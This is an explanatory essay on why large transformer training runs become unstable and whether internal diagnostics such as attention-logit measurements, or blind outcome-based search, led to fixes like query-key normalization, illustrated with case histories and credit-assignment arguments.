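# Internal diagnostics versus blind search in the discovery of training-stability fixes

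## Why large models become unstable and what can be measured

Training instability is the tendency of a neural network's training run to suddenly go off course or fail outright. It is a familiar problem with large transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and an expensive one, because a single run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months. In recent years engineers have adopted a few small changes that make it rarer. Some of the people behind these changes had been measuring quantities inside the network, such as the size of its internal signals, while others tried a change and kept it because the results improved. How much the internal measurements helped is partly a question of engineering history, but it also bears on whether research into the inner workings of neural networks speeds up the development of more capable AI. Answering it requires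 knowing how runs fail and what engineers can measure during a run.

### Training runs, spikes and divergence

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a piece of text. Training repeats the same step many times, starting each time by computing the loss on a batch of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the batch. The training program then computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight, and an optimizer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move.

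If the learning rate is too high, the optimizer overshoots. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The lowest points form a curved valley where w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². When the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, each step lands higher on the opposite wall than the point it left, and the loss shoots up. The bouncing can also carry the weights to a flatter stretch of the valley, where the same learning rate is safe and the loss comes back down. Whether loss spikes in large training runs happen this way is still an open question.

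A loss spike is a sudden rise in training loss that soon reverses. The 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, had 376 of them during training. In one, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. In another, it rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still elevated more than 400 steps after the spike began. The run then resumed from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) about 2,100 steps before the spike, and the same stretch went smoothly the second time.

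Divergence is a rise in loss that does not reverse, though the exact threshold is a matter of convention. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as diverged once its loss has stayed more than 0.5 nats per token (units of the natural logarithm) above its previous minimum for 600 consecutive steps. At that point the model typically gives the right token about 40% less probability than it did at its best. Four of the paper's runs used the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and the same proportion of random noise in the text, and differed only in the random seed. Two diverged, and one of the other two spiked but recovered. A single run is therefore weak evidence about a change in design. Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment with 20 seeds, and anyone who judges a fix by outcomes alone needs a similar number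 of runs, unless they can make untreated runs fail reliably, for instance by raising the learning rate.

The shape of the loss curve does not identify the cause either. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces one class of spikes to the optimizer Adam, which scales each weight's step using a running average of its squared gradients. When that average lags behind the current gradients, the step can be too large. A faster-moving average made spikes less frequent in a 187-million-parameter model. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes failures that appear only after prolonged training and never recover. It attributes them to limited arithmetic precision, which turns otherwise harmless growth in the model's output values into a breakdown. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues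 studied slow divergence rather than fast spikes. They focused on two sets of numbers called logits, one inside the attention layers and one at the network's output.

### Attention and the softmax

Attention moves information between tokens in a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defined the standard version. Each layer contains many attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of information would be useful at that token's position, the key encodes what sort the position offers, and the value is the information itself. The attention logit for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. For each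 query, a softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output for that token is the weighted average of the values.

In a hypothetical example, an attention head with d = 4 processes the tokens "the", "cat" and "slept". The query at "slept" is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys for the three tokens are (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0).

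- The dot products are 2, 4 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives the logits 1, 2 and 0.
- The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, with a total of 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090.
- If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is (0.335, 0.755), which draws mostly on "cat" and somewhat on the other two.

If training lengthens the query and the keys without changing their directions, each logit scales with the product of the two lengths, so doubling both multiplies every logit by four.

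| Length of query and keys | Logits | Attention weights | Entropy of the weights | Slope for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1, 2, 0 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| doubled | 4, 8, 0 | 0.018, 0.982, 0.0003 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| quadrupled | 16, 32, 0 | almost exactly 0, 1, 0 | 0.000002 | 0.0000001 |

The last column is the change in the weight on "cat" per unit change in its logit, which for a softmax weight a equals a(1 − a). The gradient is multiplied by this factor and similar ones on its way back to the matrices that produce queries and keys. When nearly all the weight is on a single token, these factors are close to zero and the head gets hardly any signal to correct its choice, which is called softmax saturation. The 2017 paper already described this as a suspected problem, and its division by √d offsets the growth in dot products that comes from using queries and keys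 with more numbers, but not growth during training. Wortsman and colleagues found growth during training in both small and large models once the learning rate was high enough. Their measurements suggest that the dot products grew because the queries and keys increased in magnitude, with no increase in how well they align.

Saturation plausibly explains why large logits are harmful, though probably not completely. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this directly in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. They multiplied all the attention logits of an image-recognition transformer by ten partway through training. At epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the learning rate was still warming up, this made the attention weights collapse, the curvature of the loss exceeded the threshold for stable steps, and training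 became unstable. At epoch 50, the model recovered but with lower accuracy. Large logits can therefore cause instability, seemingly in part by increasing the curvature of the loss. Wortsman and colleagues saw the same instability in a variant of attention without a softmax, which is evidence against an explanation based on the softmax alone.

A second softmax, at the end of the network, converts the output logits, one yⱼ for each token in the vocabulary, into probabilities by dividing each exp(yⱼ) by the normalizer Z, the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every output logit changes Z but none of the probabilities, so the ordinary loss does not penalize such a shift. Late in training, the logits can drift to very negative values and destabilize the run.

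Four fixes recur in accounts of these problems. Query-key normalization rescales queries and keys to a standard size before their dot product, which limits the attention logits. Z-loss adds a small penalty when the output normalizer Z differs from 1. Logit soft-capping smoothly compresses logits to keep them within a chosen bound. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned, input-dependent factor, which lets the network reduce the head's contribution.

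### Levels of measurement

The easiest evidence to collect about a run is its outcome: the loss, benchmark scores, and whether the run diverged. Training already computes the loss at every step, so recording it takes almost no extra computation, and benchmarks take a little at each checkpoint. The *K2-Horizon* team automated its monitoring of the loss. Every half hour, a program checked the last 35 minutes of loss values and returned the run to an earlier checkpoint if ten consecutive steps were all above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. This kind of monitor reacts only once a failure has begun and doesn't identify the cause. Late in the first phase, the run kept failing in the same stretch. It resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got through only after a rollback to an earlier one.

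However, outcomes can hold more information than a threshold extracts. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) computed a simple measure of how jagged the recent loss curve was in transformers learning addition on a clock face. It gave advance warning of all 23 loss spikes, with about 2.4 false alarms per 10,000 steps, though this is a toy task and the rule may not carry over to a large run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a more practical case. The company's 3-billion-parameter model had a loss curve that looked fine, but it lagged behind a smaller predecessor on benchmarks. The team located the faulty component by comparing two models that differed only in how the software split the work across processors.

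The global gradient norm is the length of the whole gradient, a single number for the entire network. Training programs usually compute it already, to shrink any gradient that exceeds a limit, so tracking it too adds almost no computation. Google's *FAQ* on debugging training recommends it as a sign of instability. It seems to have little value as a warning, at least in the one large run with a careful analysis. In *K2-Horizon*, a spike was more likely after a rise in the gradient norm only if the rise came in the last ten steps, and the team suspected that such a late rise was already part of the spike.

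Fuller internal diagnostics begin with statistics that summarize one part of the network. The largest attention logit shows how near a head is to saturation. Attention entropy, the sum of −a log a over the attention weights a, gives similar information. It is high when a head spreads its attention and near zero when the weights are one-hot. Activation norms measure the size of the vectors that pass between layers. Such norms add little overhead. Karlov and Kravatskiy point out that logging the length of the weights or the gradient adds one number per recorded step, and *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) proposes a statistic on key lengths that needs one maximum and one sum per head.

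The largest attention logit is harder to obtain. Most large runs use FlashAttention, a fast implementation that works through the logits in small blocks and never stores the full table, which for a 16,000-token text would have some 256 million entries per head. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* that reading the maximum requires either changing that code or computing attention a second time, "both unacceptable in a large training run". This seems too strong, since MagiAttention's *Support Muon QK-Clip* reports that making the change in an attention library reduced throughput by about 1–2.5% in ordinary cases and 2–3.5% in harder ones. The obstacle is mostly the engineering work, and where nobody has done it, the largest logit is unavailable. The training library MaxText, for example, stops with an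 error if a user asks for it alongside FlashAttention on GPUs.

Internal measurements take extra effort, but they can give an earlier or more specific signal than the loss. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, excessive learning rates and noisy text could cause divergence equally often, but the largest attention logit at step 1,000 differed between the two. Settings with too high a learning rate began to diverge when this logit was above roughly 4,000. Settings with noisy data began to diverge above roughly 1,800 and never reached 4,000. An engineer who saw only the loss would not know whether to lower the learning rate or clean the data. (Query-key normalization stopped both kinds of failure, so an engineer could choose that remedy without the diagnosis.) Huang and colleagues found an earlier signal when they deliberately corrupted the arithmetic of FlashAttention in an 8-billion-parameter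 model. A statistic on recent changes to the attention weights had become abnormal by step 15,000, while the loss was still falling, and the loss began to rise only around step 19,000. However, unlike an engineer facing an unexplained failure, they knew which fault to look for and had a healthy run for comparison.

The most detailed measurements track individual attention heads. A researcher records each head's attention weights and tries to work out which tokens it picks out and why. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) does this for a one-layer transformer with eight heads on an artificial task. The entropy of two heads fell just as the loss on one part of the task dropped to zero, and their attention patterns matched that part. The computation can be quick. Huang and colleagues timed their analysis of weight changes at about 0.12 seconds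 for a matrix of size 4,000 on a single processor, so a thousand heads of that size would take about two minutes per check. The researcher's own work takes longer, because someone has to decide which heads to examine and what would count as an explanation, and a large language model doesn't come with the known solution that an artificial task provides.

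## Setting the question: found without what, and by when?

Whether engineers would have found a stability fix without looking inside the network depends on what counts as finding it, which measurements are off limits, and how long they get. People who disagree may be answering different versions of the question.

### Invention, recognition and adoption

A fix can enter engineering practice through three separate events. Invention is the first time someone describes a change to the network and tries it, for any purpose. Recognition is the first time someone shows that the change cures an instability, meaning that comparable runs fail without it and survive with it. Adoption happens when teams use the change in their large runs. Adoption can come before recognition, for example if a team keeps a component because it improves benchmark scores and only later notices that its runs crash less.

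Long gaps between such events are common in the history of science. Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, gives the example of oxygen, which Joseph Priestley and Carl Wilhelm Scheele both discovered but Antoine Lavoisier recognized as a separate element. Other biologists took 35 years to rediscover Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. Merton (1963) writes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that published findings often go unnoticed in this way.

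Internal diagnostics can matter for one event in a fix's history and not for another. Suppose a team adds a normalization layer to a small model because it raises accuracy. Years later, a second team sees attention logits climb before a crash, tries the layer, and the crash goes away. A third team copies the second team's settings because that run finished. Diagnostics played no part in the layer's invention, but they led directly to the second team's recognition that it improves stability. They influenced the third team's adoption only through the second team's success.

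An engineer who adds the layer to a run that always diverges, and sees it finish, has recognized a fix without knowing what caused the divergence. Outcomes alone can therefore be enough to recognize a fix, if the setting fails reliably or the engineer repeats the runs many times.

### Which measurements to take away

"Without internal diagnostics" could describe at least three situations.

| Baseline | What engineers can see | What they lack |
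|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Loss, benchmark scores, whether the run diverged | Every measurement inside the network |
| Gradient norm allowed | The same, plus the global gradient norm | Anything that singles out a part of the network |
| Ordinary telemetry allowed | The same, plus routinely logged statistics such as activation norms and the largest attention logit | Work on mechanisms, such as examining individual heads or running experiments to learn why a quantity grows |

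Blind search in the strict sense is the outcomes-only baseline. Comparing against it is clean but somewhat artificial, since most training programs compute the gradient norm anyway. The telemetry baseline is probably closest to how a well-run laboratory without interpretability researchers works.

The choice of standard can reverse the verdict. Suppose an engineer sees the largest attention logit rising on a dashboard and decides to cap it. The discovery depended on internal measurement by the outcomes-only standard, but by the telemetry standard it needed nothing beyond the telemetry itself, because nobody had to work out why the logits grew. Such a case is good evidence that logging is useful, but much weaker evidence that research into mechanisms is "actionable", in the sense of leading people to build or train models differently.

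All three baselines limit what an engineer can measure but allow any reasoning. The division by √d in standard attention, for instance, rests on an argument about the size of dot products that can be worked out on paper. An engineer who makes the well-chosen guess that large logits are harmful, bounds them, and judges the result by the loss is still doing blind search.

Everything else should stay as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the usual convention, due to the philosopher David Lewis. To ask what would have happened without an event, we hold the past fixed until just before it, and don't reason backwards to what would have prevented it. Here, that means the same hardware, budgets and earlier papers, and the same wish to stop runs from crashing. But the measurement has to be removed for every team. If only one team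 loses it, the exercise may show only that another team had it too.

### Delay instead of yes or no

Counterfactual delay is how much later a fix would have been recognized or adopted if nobody had inspected the network's internals. Estimating it is more informative than asking whether the fix would have been found at all, because someone would probably stumble on almost any simple change given unlimited time.

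In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy works through the arithmetic for research ideas in general. If someone else has a constant chance p of publishing an idea each year, the chance that nobody has done so after T years is (1 − p)^T. If p is 2–3%, there is a 54–67% chance that the idea will still be unpublished after 20 years. If p is 10%, that chance falls to 12%.

Suppose instead that p is 50%. Over 20 years, the 10% idea and the 50% idea are both very likely to be found. But the median wait is about six and a half years for the 10% idea and one year for the 50% idea. Six and a half years is roughly the time from the paper that introduced the transformer to the study of small-scale instabilities by Wortsman and colleagues.

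The constant chance is a simplification, and Clancy notes that the true rate could rise or fall as related knowledge accumulates. For training stability it probably rises, because failures become more expensive as models grow, so more people look for a fix. A long delay may also do little harm if engineers can work around the problem in the meantime by lowering the learning rate or restarting from checkpoints.

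### When two routes lead to the same fix

Suppose one team finds a fix by diagnosis and another finds the same fix by an ablation sweep. Either route would have been enough, which philosophers call overdetermination. Say the fix saves 100 units of computing time. If one route were removed, the other would still provide the fix. Each route's marginal credit, the value with it minus the value without it, is therefore 100 − 100 = 0, even though the fix is worth 100.

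The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could have arrived.

| Order of arrival | Diagnosis adds | Sweep adds |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, then sweep | 100 | 0 |
| Sweep, then diagnosis | 0 | 100 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 |

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, makes the same point with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so each gets zero marginal credit and half the Shapley credit. The Shapley formula follows from a few conditions: credits add up to the total, equivalent contributors get equal shares, credits for separate projects can be summed, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. Marginal credits add up to less than the total in the calculus case, but they can also add up to more. If the diagnosis located the fault and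 the sweep picked the remedy, and neither would have worked alone, each has a marginal credit of 100 and the two sum to 200.

In practice, one route usually finds the fix later than the other. Suppose the fix is worth 10 units a month for the two years after the diagnosis, and the sweep would find it six months after the diagnosis does. The diagnosis alone yields 240 units, the sweep alone yields 180, and the two together yield 240. The marginal credit of the diagnosis is then 60, the value of the six months saved. Its Shapley value is 150, the average of 240 (if it is counted first) and 60 (if it is counted second), and the sweep gets the other 90.

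The relevant figure is 60 if the question is how much time inspection saved, or if a laboratory will run sweeps anyway and is deciding whether to add diagnostics. Sempere prefers Shapley values because people who maximize their own marginal credit can coordinate badly. Shapley values also seem a fair way to divide credit for past work, but the shares depend on who counts as a contributor. In the first example, if three laboratories had each run a sufficient sweep, the diagnosis would get 25 units instead of 50, even though the diagnosis itself was the same.

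In these examples both routes are followed to the end, but often only one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two assassins, one of whom holds fire on seeing the other shoot. The shot caused the death, but without it the other assassin would have killed the victim. Philosophers call this preemption. A laboratory that cancels a sweep after reading about another team's fix is like the assassin who held fire, and there is no record of what its sweep would have found.

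### How often discoveries have a second finder

Sociologists have long collected cases in which several people made the same discovery independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on a single inventor. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, goes further and claims that two or more teams invent almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time.

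A list of such cases shows that they occur, but estimating their rate also requires counting the discoveries that had only one finder. Clancy reviews several attempts to estimate this rate, and *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* adds another, based on about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970.

| Sample | Share with more than one finder |
|---|---|
| Research projects in a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | About 2.5% |
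| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patents, judged by formal disputes over who invented first | 0.02% |
| Historic inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% (multiple successes or near-successes) |

Differences in importance probably explain much of the gap between the last row and the others. Important problems attract more people, and the historical sample contains only inventions that turned out to matter. Among the protein structures, those with several finders averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The historical count is also broader because it includes near-successes. Adding serious failed attempts and workable early descriptions raises the share to 55%.

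Simonton doubts that such cases show that discoveries are inevitable. Many supposedly independent finders knew of each other's work, and many "identical" inventions differed in substance. In one study, at least ten years separated the first and last finders in more than a third of the multiple discoveries. Simonton also notes that discoveries with one finder outnumber those with several, and that the number of finders per discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when many people each have a small chance of success.

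That is a good argument against strict inevitability, but it is compatible with a lot of redundancy. If a potential discovery has λ finders on average, the chance that someone else would have made it after one finder was removed is 1 − e^(−λ). With λ = 1, 37% of potential discoveries have a single finder and 26% have more than one, yet someone else would have made the discovery 63% of the time.

Stability fixes plausibly belong near the upper end of these rates. Every laboratory that trains large models knows that a crashed run is expensive, and the fixes are small changes to a few well-known components. Clancy argues that ideas are fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards. That might apply to a normalization layer invented for another purpose, but hardly to the search for a fix once runs are failing.

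The rates count second finders regardless of method, but a second team that also inspected attention logits gives no evidence about blind search. The rates also leave out people who stopped because someone else had published first. Simonton reports that the average gap between duplicate discoveries shrank from about 86 years in the 16th century to about 2 in the 20th, and attributes this to faster communication. Preprints now go online within days, so the lack of a recorded second finder is only weak evidence that no second route existed.

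### Reading the record

Authors usually describe why they tried something after they know that it worked. An explanation in terms of attention logits may have guided the work, or they may have added it once the loss had improved. Merton gives reasons to distrust scientists' accounts of their own motives. One book quotes a biographical sketch that described the surgeon W. S. Halsted as indifferent to who had made a discovery first, then later prints a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated a rival's work by five or six years. A plot of internal measurements in a paper doesn't show whether someone made them before or after finding the fix. Evidence that the measurements led to the fix has to place them before it, ideally through dated drafts, code changes or training logs. An admission that a component was added simply because it lowered the loss deserves some extra weight, since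 researchers generally prefer to have had a reason.

Unpublished work biases the record in both directions. A company may use a fix for a year before anyone outside hears of it, so the first publication gives only the latest possible date for the invention. If the company found the fix by a sweep, blind search looks less effective than it was. Failed sweeps also go unpublished, which makes blind search look better than it was. Merton makes the general point that historians know who solved a problem but rarely know how many others tried and failed.

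The choice of cases also creates a bias. Query-key normalization, z-loss, soft-capping and gated attention are familiar partly because people can explain what they do. A change to an initialization or optimizer setting that prevented just as many crashes but had no explanation might be recorded only in a configuration file. Conclusions based on these four fixes alone would therefore probably overstate the contribution of diagnostics.

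Apparent independence also needs checking. John Dollond patented a lens free of color distortion some thirty years after Chester Moore Hall had secretly made one, and Simonton notes that Dollond had indirectly learned that it was possible. Ablation sweeps can also depend on earlier work, because someone must choose which components to test. If a sweep selects a normalization layer that was already in the literature, the result can count as evidence about recognition or adoption but not about invention. If an earlier diagnosis put that layer on the list, then diagnostics contributed even to the recognition. If the sweep did not depend on the diagnosis, the fix would have arrived no later than the sweep did, even without the diagnosis.

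For each fix, the questions are therefore:

- Who first described the change, for what purpose, and had they measured anything inside a network?
- Who first showed that it prevents a failure, and would the loss and the rate of divergence have been enough to show it?
- What persuaded teams to use it in large runs?
- Which of these events would still have happened with outcomes only, with the gradient norm, and with ordinary telemetry?
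- Did anyone reach the fix by a different method, when, and what did they already know?
- How long would recognition and adoption have taken without inspection, as a range?

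## Query-key normalization: invented for translation, recognized through attention logits

Query-key (QK) normalization appeared in October 2020 as a way to improve machine translation. Its inventors supported it with a benchmark score and an argument about the softmax. In February 2023 a Google team, working from a plot of attention logits, used it on an image model whose larger versions diverged in training. It has since become a common component of large language models.

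### The formula and its limit

Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, changed a single step of attention. They divide each query and each key by its own length, so that the dot product becomes the cosine of the angle between them, and then multiply by a learned number g:

logit = g · (q/‖q‖) · (k/‖k‖)

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so every logit lies between −g and g, however long the queries and keys grow. The factor g replaces the usual division by √d. Without it, the logits would lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax could give one token at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another, and a head could never ignore an irrelevant word. Henry and colleagues initialize g to log₂(L² − L), where L is the 97.5th percentile of sentence length in the training data. This is about 12.5 for their data.

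Most later models use LayerNorm or RMSNorm instead. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, and LayerNorm first subtracts their average. Both give a vector of length √d. The model takes the ordinary dot product and divides it by √d as before, so a logit can't exceed √d · √d / √d = √d, which is about 11.3 for a head with 128 entries. Both usually also multiply each entry by a learned gain, which changes the limit to √d times the largest product of a query gain and the matching key gain. In every version, training can raise the limit by changing the learned numbers that set it.

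In the earlier example with "the", "cat" and "slept", RMSNorm without gains changes the logits from 1, 2 and 0 to 1.63, 1.89 and 0, and the attention weights become 0.40, 0.52 and 0.08. Quadrupling the lengths of the query and the keys, which previously put almost all the weight on "cat", no longer affects the weights.

### A gain in translation

Henry and colleagues began with an argument that doesn't require looking inside a trained network. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In their example, the logits 760, 752 and 750 differ by little more than 1%, yet the softmax gives the first one 99.96% of the weight, as it would for 12, 4 and 2. Since dot products have no upper limit, they conjectured that small relative differences could let one logit suppress the rest and restrict the patterns a head can learn.

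The change was also a small modification of existing work. The team started from a 2019 translation model by Toan Nguyen and Julian Salazar, who had combined three normalization techniques, each adding about 0.3 BLEU (a score for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one). One of these techniques normalized queries, keys and values before the layer split them into heads. Henry and colleagues normalized only queries and keys, after the split.

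Their model beat the earlier one on all five language pairs, by 0.928 BLEU on average. The gain was 2.2 on Galician, the smallest dataset, and averaged 0.61 on the other four pairs. The team had also replaced one of the 2019 techniques with standard layer normalization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of QK normalization.

The paper does include an internal measurement, a set of heatmaps of four attention heads from one layer. Attention is concentrated in the standard model and more diffuse in the normalized one. The paper calls this comparison "obviously not systematic" and offers it as an intuition for why the method helps. The heatmaps of the normalized model must have been made after the method was invented. Those of the standard model could have come first, but nothing in the paper suggests that they prompted the idea.

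The paper also doesn't report a failing run. The models had 31 to 48 million parameters and trained in 6 to 38 hours on a single processor. The authors planned to check whether the benefit would fade with more training data, which is roughly the opposite of expecting it to matter most in the largest models.

### The first failing runs

Thirteen months later, *Swin Transformer V2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used a similar formula in an image-recognition transformer that had trouble training when enlarged. The team plotted the size of the activations in each layer and found that, in large versions, the layers with the highest and lowest values differed by a factor of 10,000. A version with 658 million parameters could not finish training. They first moved the normalization layers, which evened out the activations. But a few pairs of pixels dominated the attention maps of some heads, especially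 after this change. The team therefore replaced the dot product with a cosine divided by a learned number τ, which is the 2020 formula with g written as 1/τ. They kept τ above 0.01, which limits this part of the logit to 100.

This recognition came from looking at individual heads, but it was incomplete. The comparison on the failing model introduced both changes together, so cosine attention might have made no difference to whether that run failed.

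*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) provides a cleaner case. When the team scaled their image model to about 8 billion parameters, the loss fell normally at first, then began rising steadily within 2,000 steps. The attention logits had grown past 50,000, and the attention weights were nearly one-hot. The team applied LayerNorm to the queries and keys, and the 8-billion-parameter model stopped diverging. They then trained a 22-billion-parameter version, more than five times the size of the largest previous comparable model.

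The Google researchers credit the method to Justin Gilmer, Andrea Schioppa and Jeremy Cohen, whose paper on the properties of training instabilities they list as forthcoming. Gilmer also worked on the 22-billion-parameter project. The researchers do not cite Henry and colleagues, so Google may have arrived at QK normalization independently, in which case the 2020 paper contributed nothing to its recognition. Given the credit to Gilmer and his co-authors, the first diagnosis probably took place in earlier work, and the public record does not show what they measured before they tried the fix.

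For most of the 28 months between the two papers, probably few people were looking for this cure. An engineer with a diverging run would have found nothing in a paper on low-resource translation to suggest trying it. Few teams had models large enough to fail in this way, and those that did had a workaround. Teams training earlier vision transformers avoided the instability by lowering the learning rate for larger models, from 0.001 to 0.0004. With QK normalization, Djolonga and colleagues could keep 0.001 at every size they compared, and the benefit over the old recipe increased with size, likely because of the higher learning rate. A team using the workaround would have seen a slightly worse model but no crash, so it would have had much less reason to look for something better.

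Once the 8-billion-parameter model was failing, the team could have used the loss alone to show that the fix works, because the failure was fast and, it seems, reliable. A trial of 5,000 steps at that size would use about 3% of the computation in the final run of 177,000 steps, assuming the same batch size, so the team could have made several blind attempts. Small models would have needed even less computation, and Wortsman and colleagues later produced the same logit growth in them by raising the learning rate. The logits gave the team a reason to try this change before the many others an engineer might think of.

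A month after the Google paper, Zhai and colleagues published a similar diagnosis based on attention entropy, but proposed a different remedy. They found that dips in entropy coincided with oscillations in the loss, and that doubling the learning rate made the entropy collapse and training diverge. Their remedy replaces each weight matrix W with γW/σ(W), where σ(W) is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector and γ is a learned number. They had proved that the lowest entropy an attention head can reach falls exponentially as the corresponding factor for its combined query and key matrices grows. A standard vision transformer diverged under seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup. With the new parameterization and without the usual layer normalization, it converged under all eight.

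Two teams with similar measurements chose different fixes, and both worked. A diagnosis of over-concentrated attention narrows the search to changes that restrain the logits, but choosing among them requires other criteria, such as simplicity or how the results compare. The timing also suggests that the diagnosis had become easy to make by early 2023. If the Google team had never looked at its attention logits, another team would probably have published the connection within months.

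### Marin 32B: a switch in the middle of a run

QK normalization was well known by 2025, but Marin, a project that trains language models in public, adopted it late. Its retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model records the step at which the team made most of its decisions. The team reused a recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters, which included a z-loss but not QK normalization. For about 70,000 steps, the loss spiked more often than it had in the smaller model but recovered quickly each time. Some people following the run told the team it was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable.

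The team tried five remedies before QK normalization.

| Step | Remedy | Why the team tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Limit the gradient norm to 0.2 instead of 1.0 | The norm was usually about 0.2 and often rose before a spike | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Shrink unusually large optimizer updates | Updates jumped before the loss did | Spikes continued, possibly less severe |
| Before 80,000 | Skip steps with unusually large updates | A tip from an outside researcher, and an example in the code of OLMo, another open model | Spikes continued |
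| 80,000 (restart) | Rebuild the optimizer's stored statistics | Update clipping needed a valid history | Stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes again |
| 80,000 (restart) | Replace the AdamW optimizer with Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole | Muon was popular and had done well in tests | Promising at first, then the loss climbed |
| 80,000 (restart) | Add QK normalization | Reports from other teams | Spikes disappeared |

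The restarts followed a spike near step 80,000, after which the loss did not return to its earlier level. The team had accidentally turned off update clipping for several thousand steps before the spike, which may have contributed to it.

To add QK normalization, the team took the weights from step 80,000, inserted the normalization into every attention layer, and raised the learning rate again from a low value over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped because the heads had learned to work with unnormalized queries and keys. It recovered after about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, or 6.5 billion according to Marin's shorter report on the spikes. Training then ran for another 80,000 steps without a spike.

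The episode used little computing time. The discarded restarts used roughly 20 billion tokens and the recovery up to 10 billion, together less than 0.5% of the 6.4 trillion tokens the finished model was trained on. These figures leave out the staff's time and any harm from 80,000 spiky steps. That harm is hard to estimate without a second run.

The team seems to have switched to QK normalization much more because other models used it than because of its own diagnosis. It measured the gradient norm and the size of the optimizer's updates, and neither of its accounts mentions attention logits. These measurements gave a warning before the loss rose, but they describe the whole network, and the remedies they suggested, which were for oversized steps, failed. The team inferred that the problem was in attention because changes to the optimizer hadn't worked and because other developers, including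 the OLMo team and Google DeepMind, had reported that QK normalization helps. The spike report calls this "what everyone else has learned". The team had initially considered QK normalization and rejected it, since its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial were stable without it, and Meta had apparently trained larger Llama 3 models without it too.

One of the retrospective's lessons is to "instrument heavily", and logging probably did help the team notice problems and judge its attempts to fix them. It's less clear how logging helped the team choose the fix that worked. The retrospective also concludes that the team should have tested QK normalization earlier, a lesson that doesn't depend on logging.

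Marin's run is also fairly good evidence that engineers can recognize a fix from outcomes alone. The team continued from the same step with and without QK normalization, and only the version with it stayed stable. An engineer only needed to have QK normalization on the list of things to try.

### When normalized logits still grow

Diagnostics have had a clearer role in refining the fix, because the learned numbers that set the limit can go wrong. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports an early case in *Swin Transformer V2*'s version, whose learned scale varied so widely during training that it needed a hard cap. Learning the scale directly, as Henry and colleagues had done, removed the problem, and finished models typically had scales between 5 and 50.

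*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports instability in transformers that predict missing entries in tables. In longer runs and larger models, the factors that multiply the attention logits grew excessively, and then the gradient norm and the loss jumped. QK normalization helped, but in a run that also had learned gains and a separate learned scale for queries, these parameters kept growing, and their growth could compound because they multiply each other. This problem would have been hard to see in the loss, which stayed almost flat, and the gradient norm rose only later.

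The team removed the gains and the extra query scale, and left one learned coefficient per head, which a mild penalty pulls toward zero. In a later comparison, combining QK normalization, a simpler scaling rule and this penalty made training stable enough for 16-bit arithmetic, which shortened a test run from 6.95 to 5.08 hours. Qu and colleagues also tried normalizing the output of attention, which was stable too but lowered accuracy in short tests, so they dropped it. They had located the problem through internal measurements, but they chose the remedy partly by comparing accuracy.

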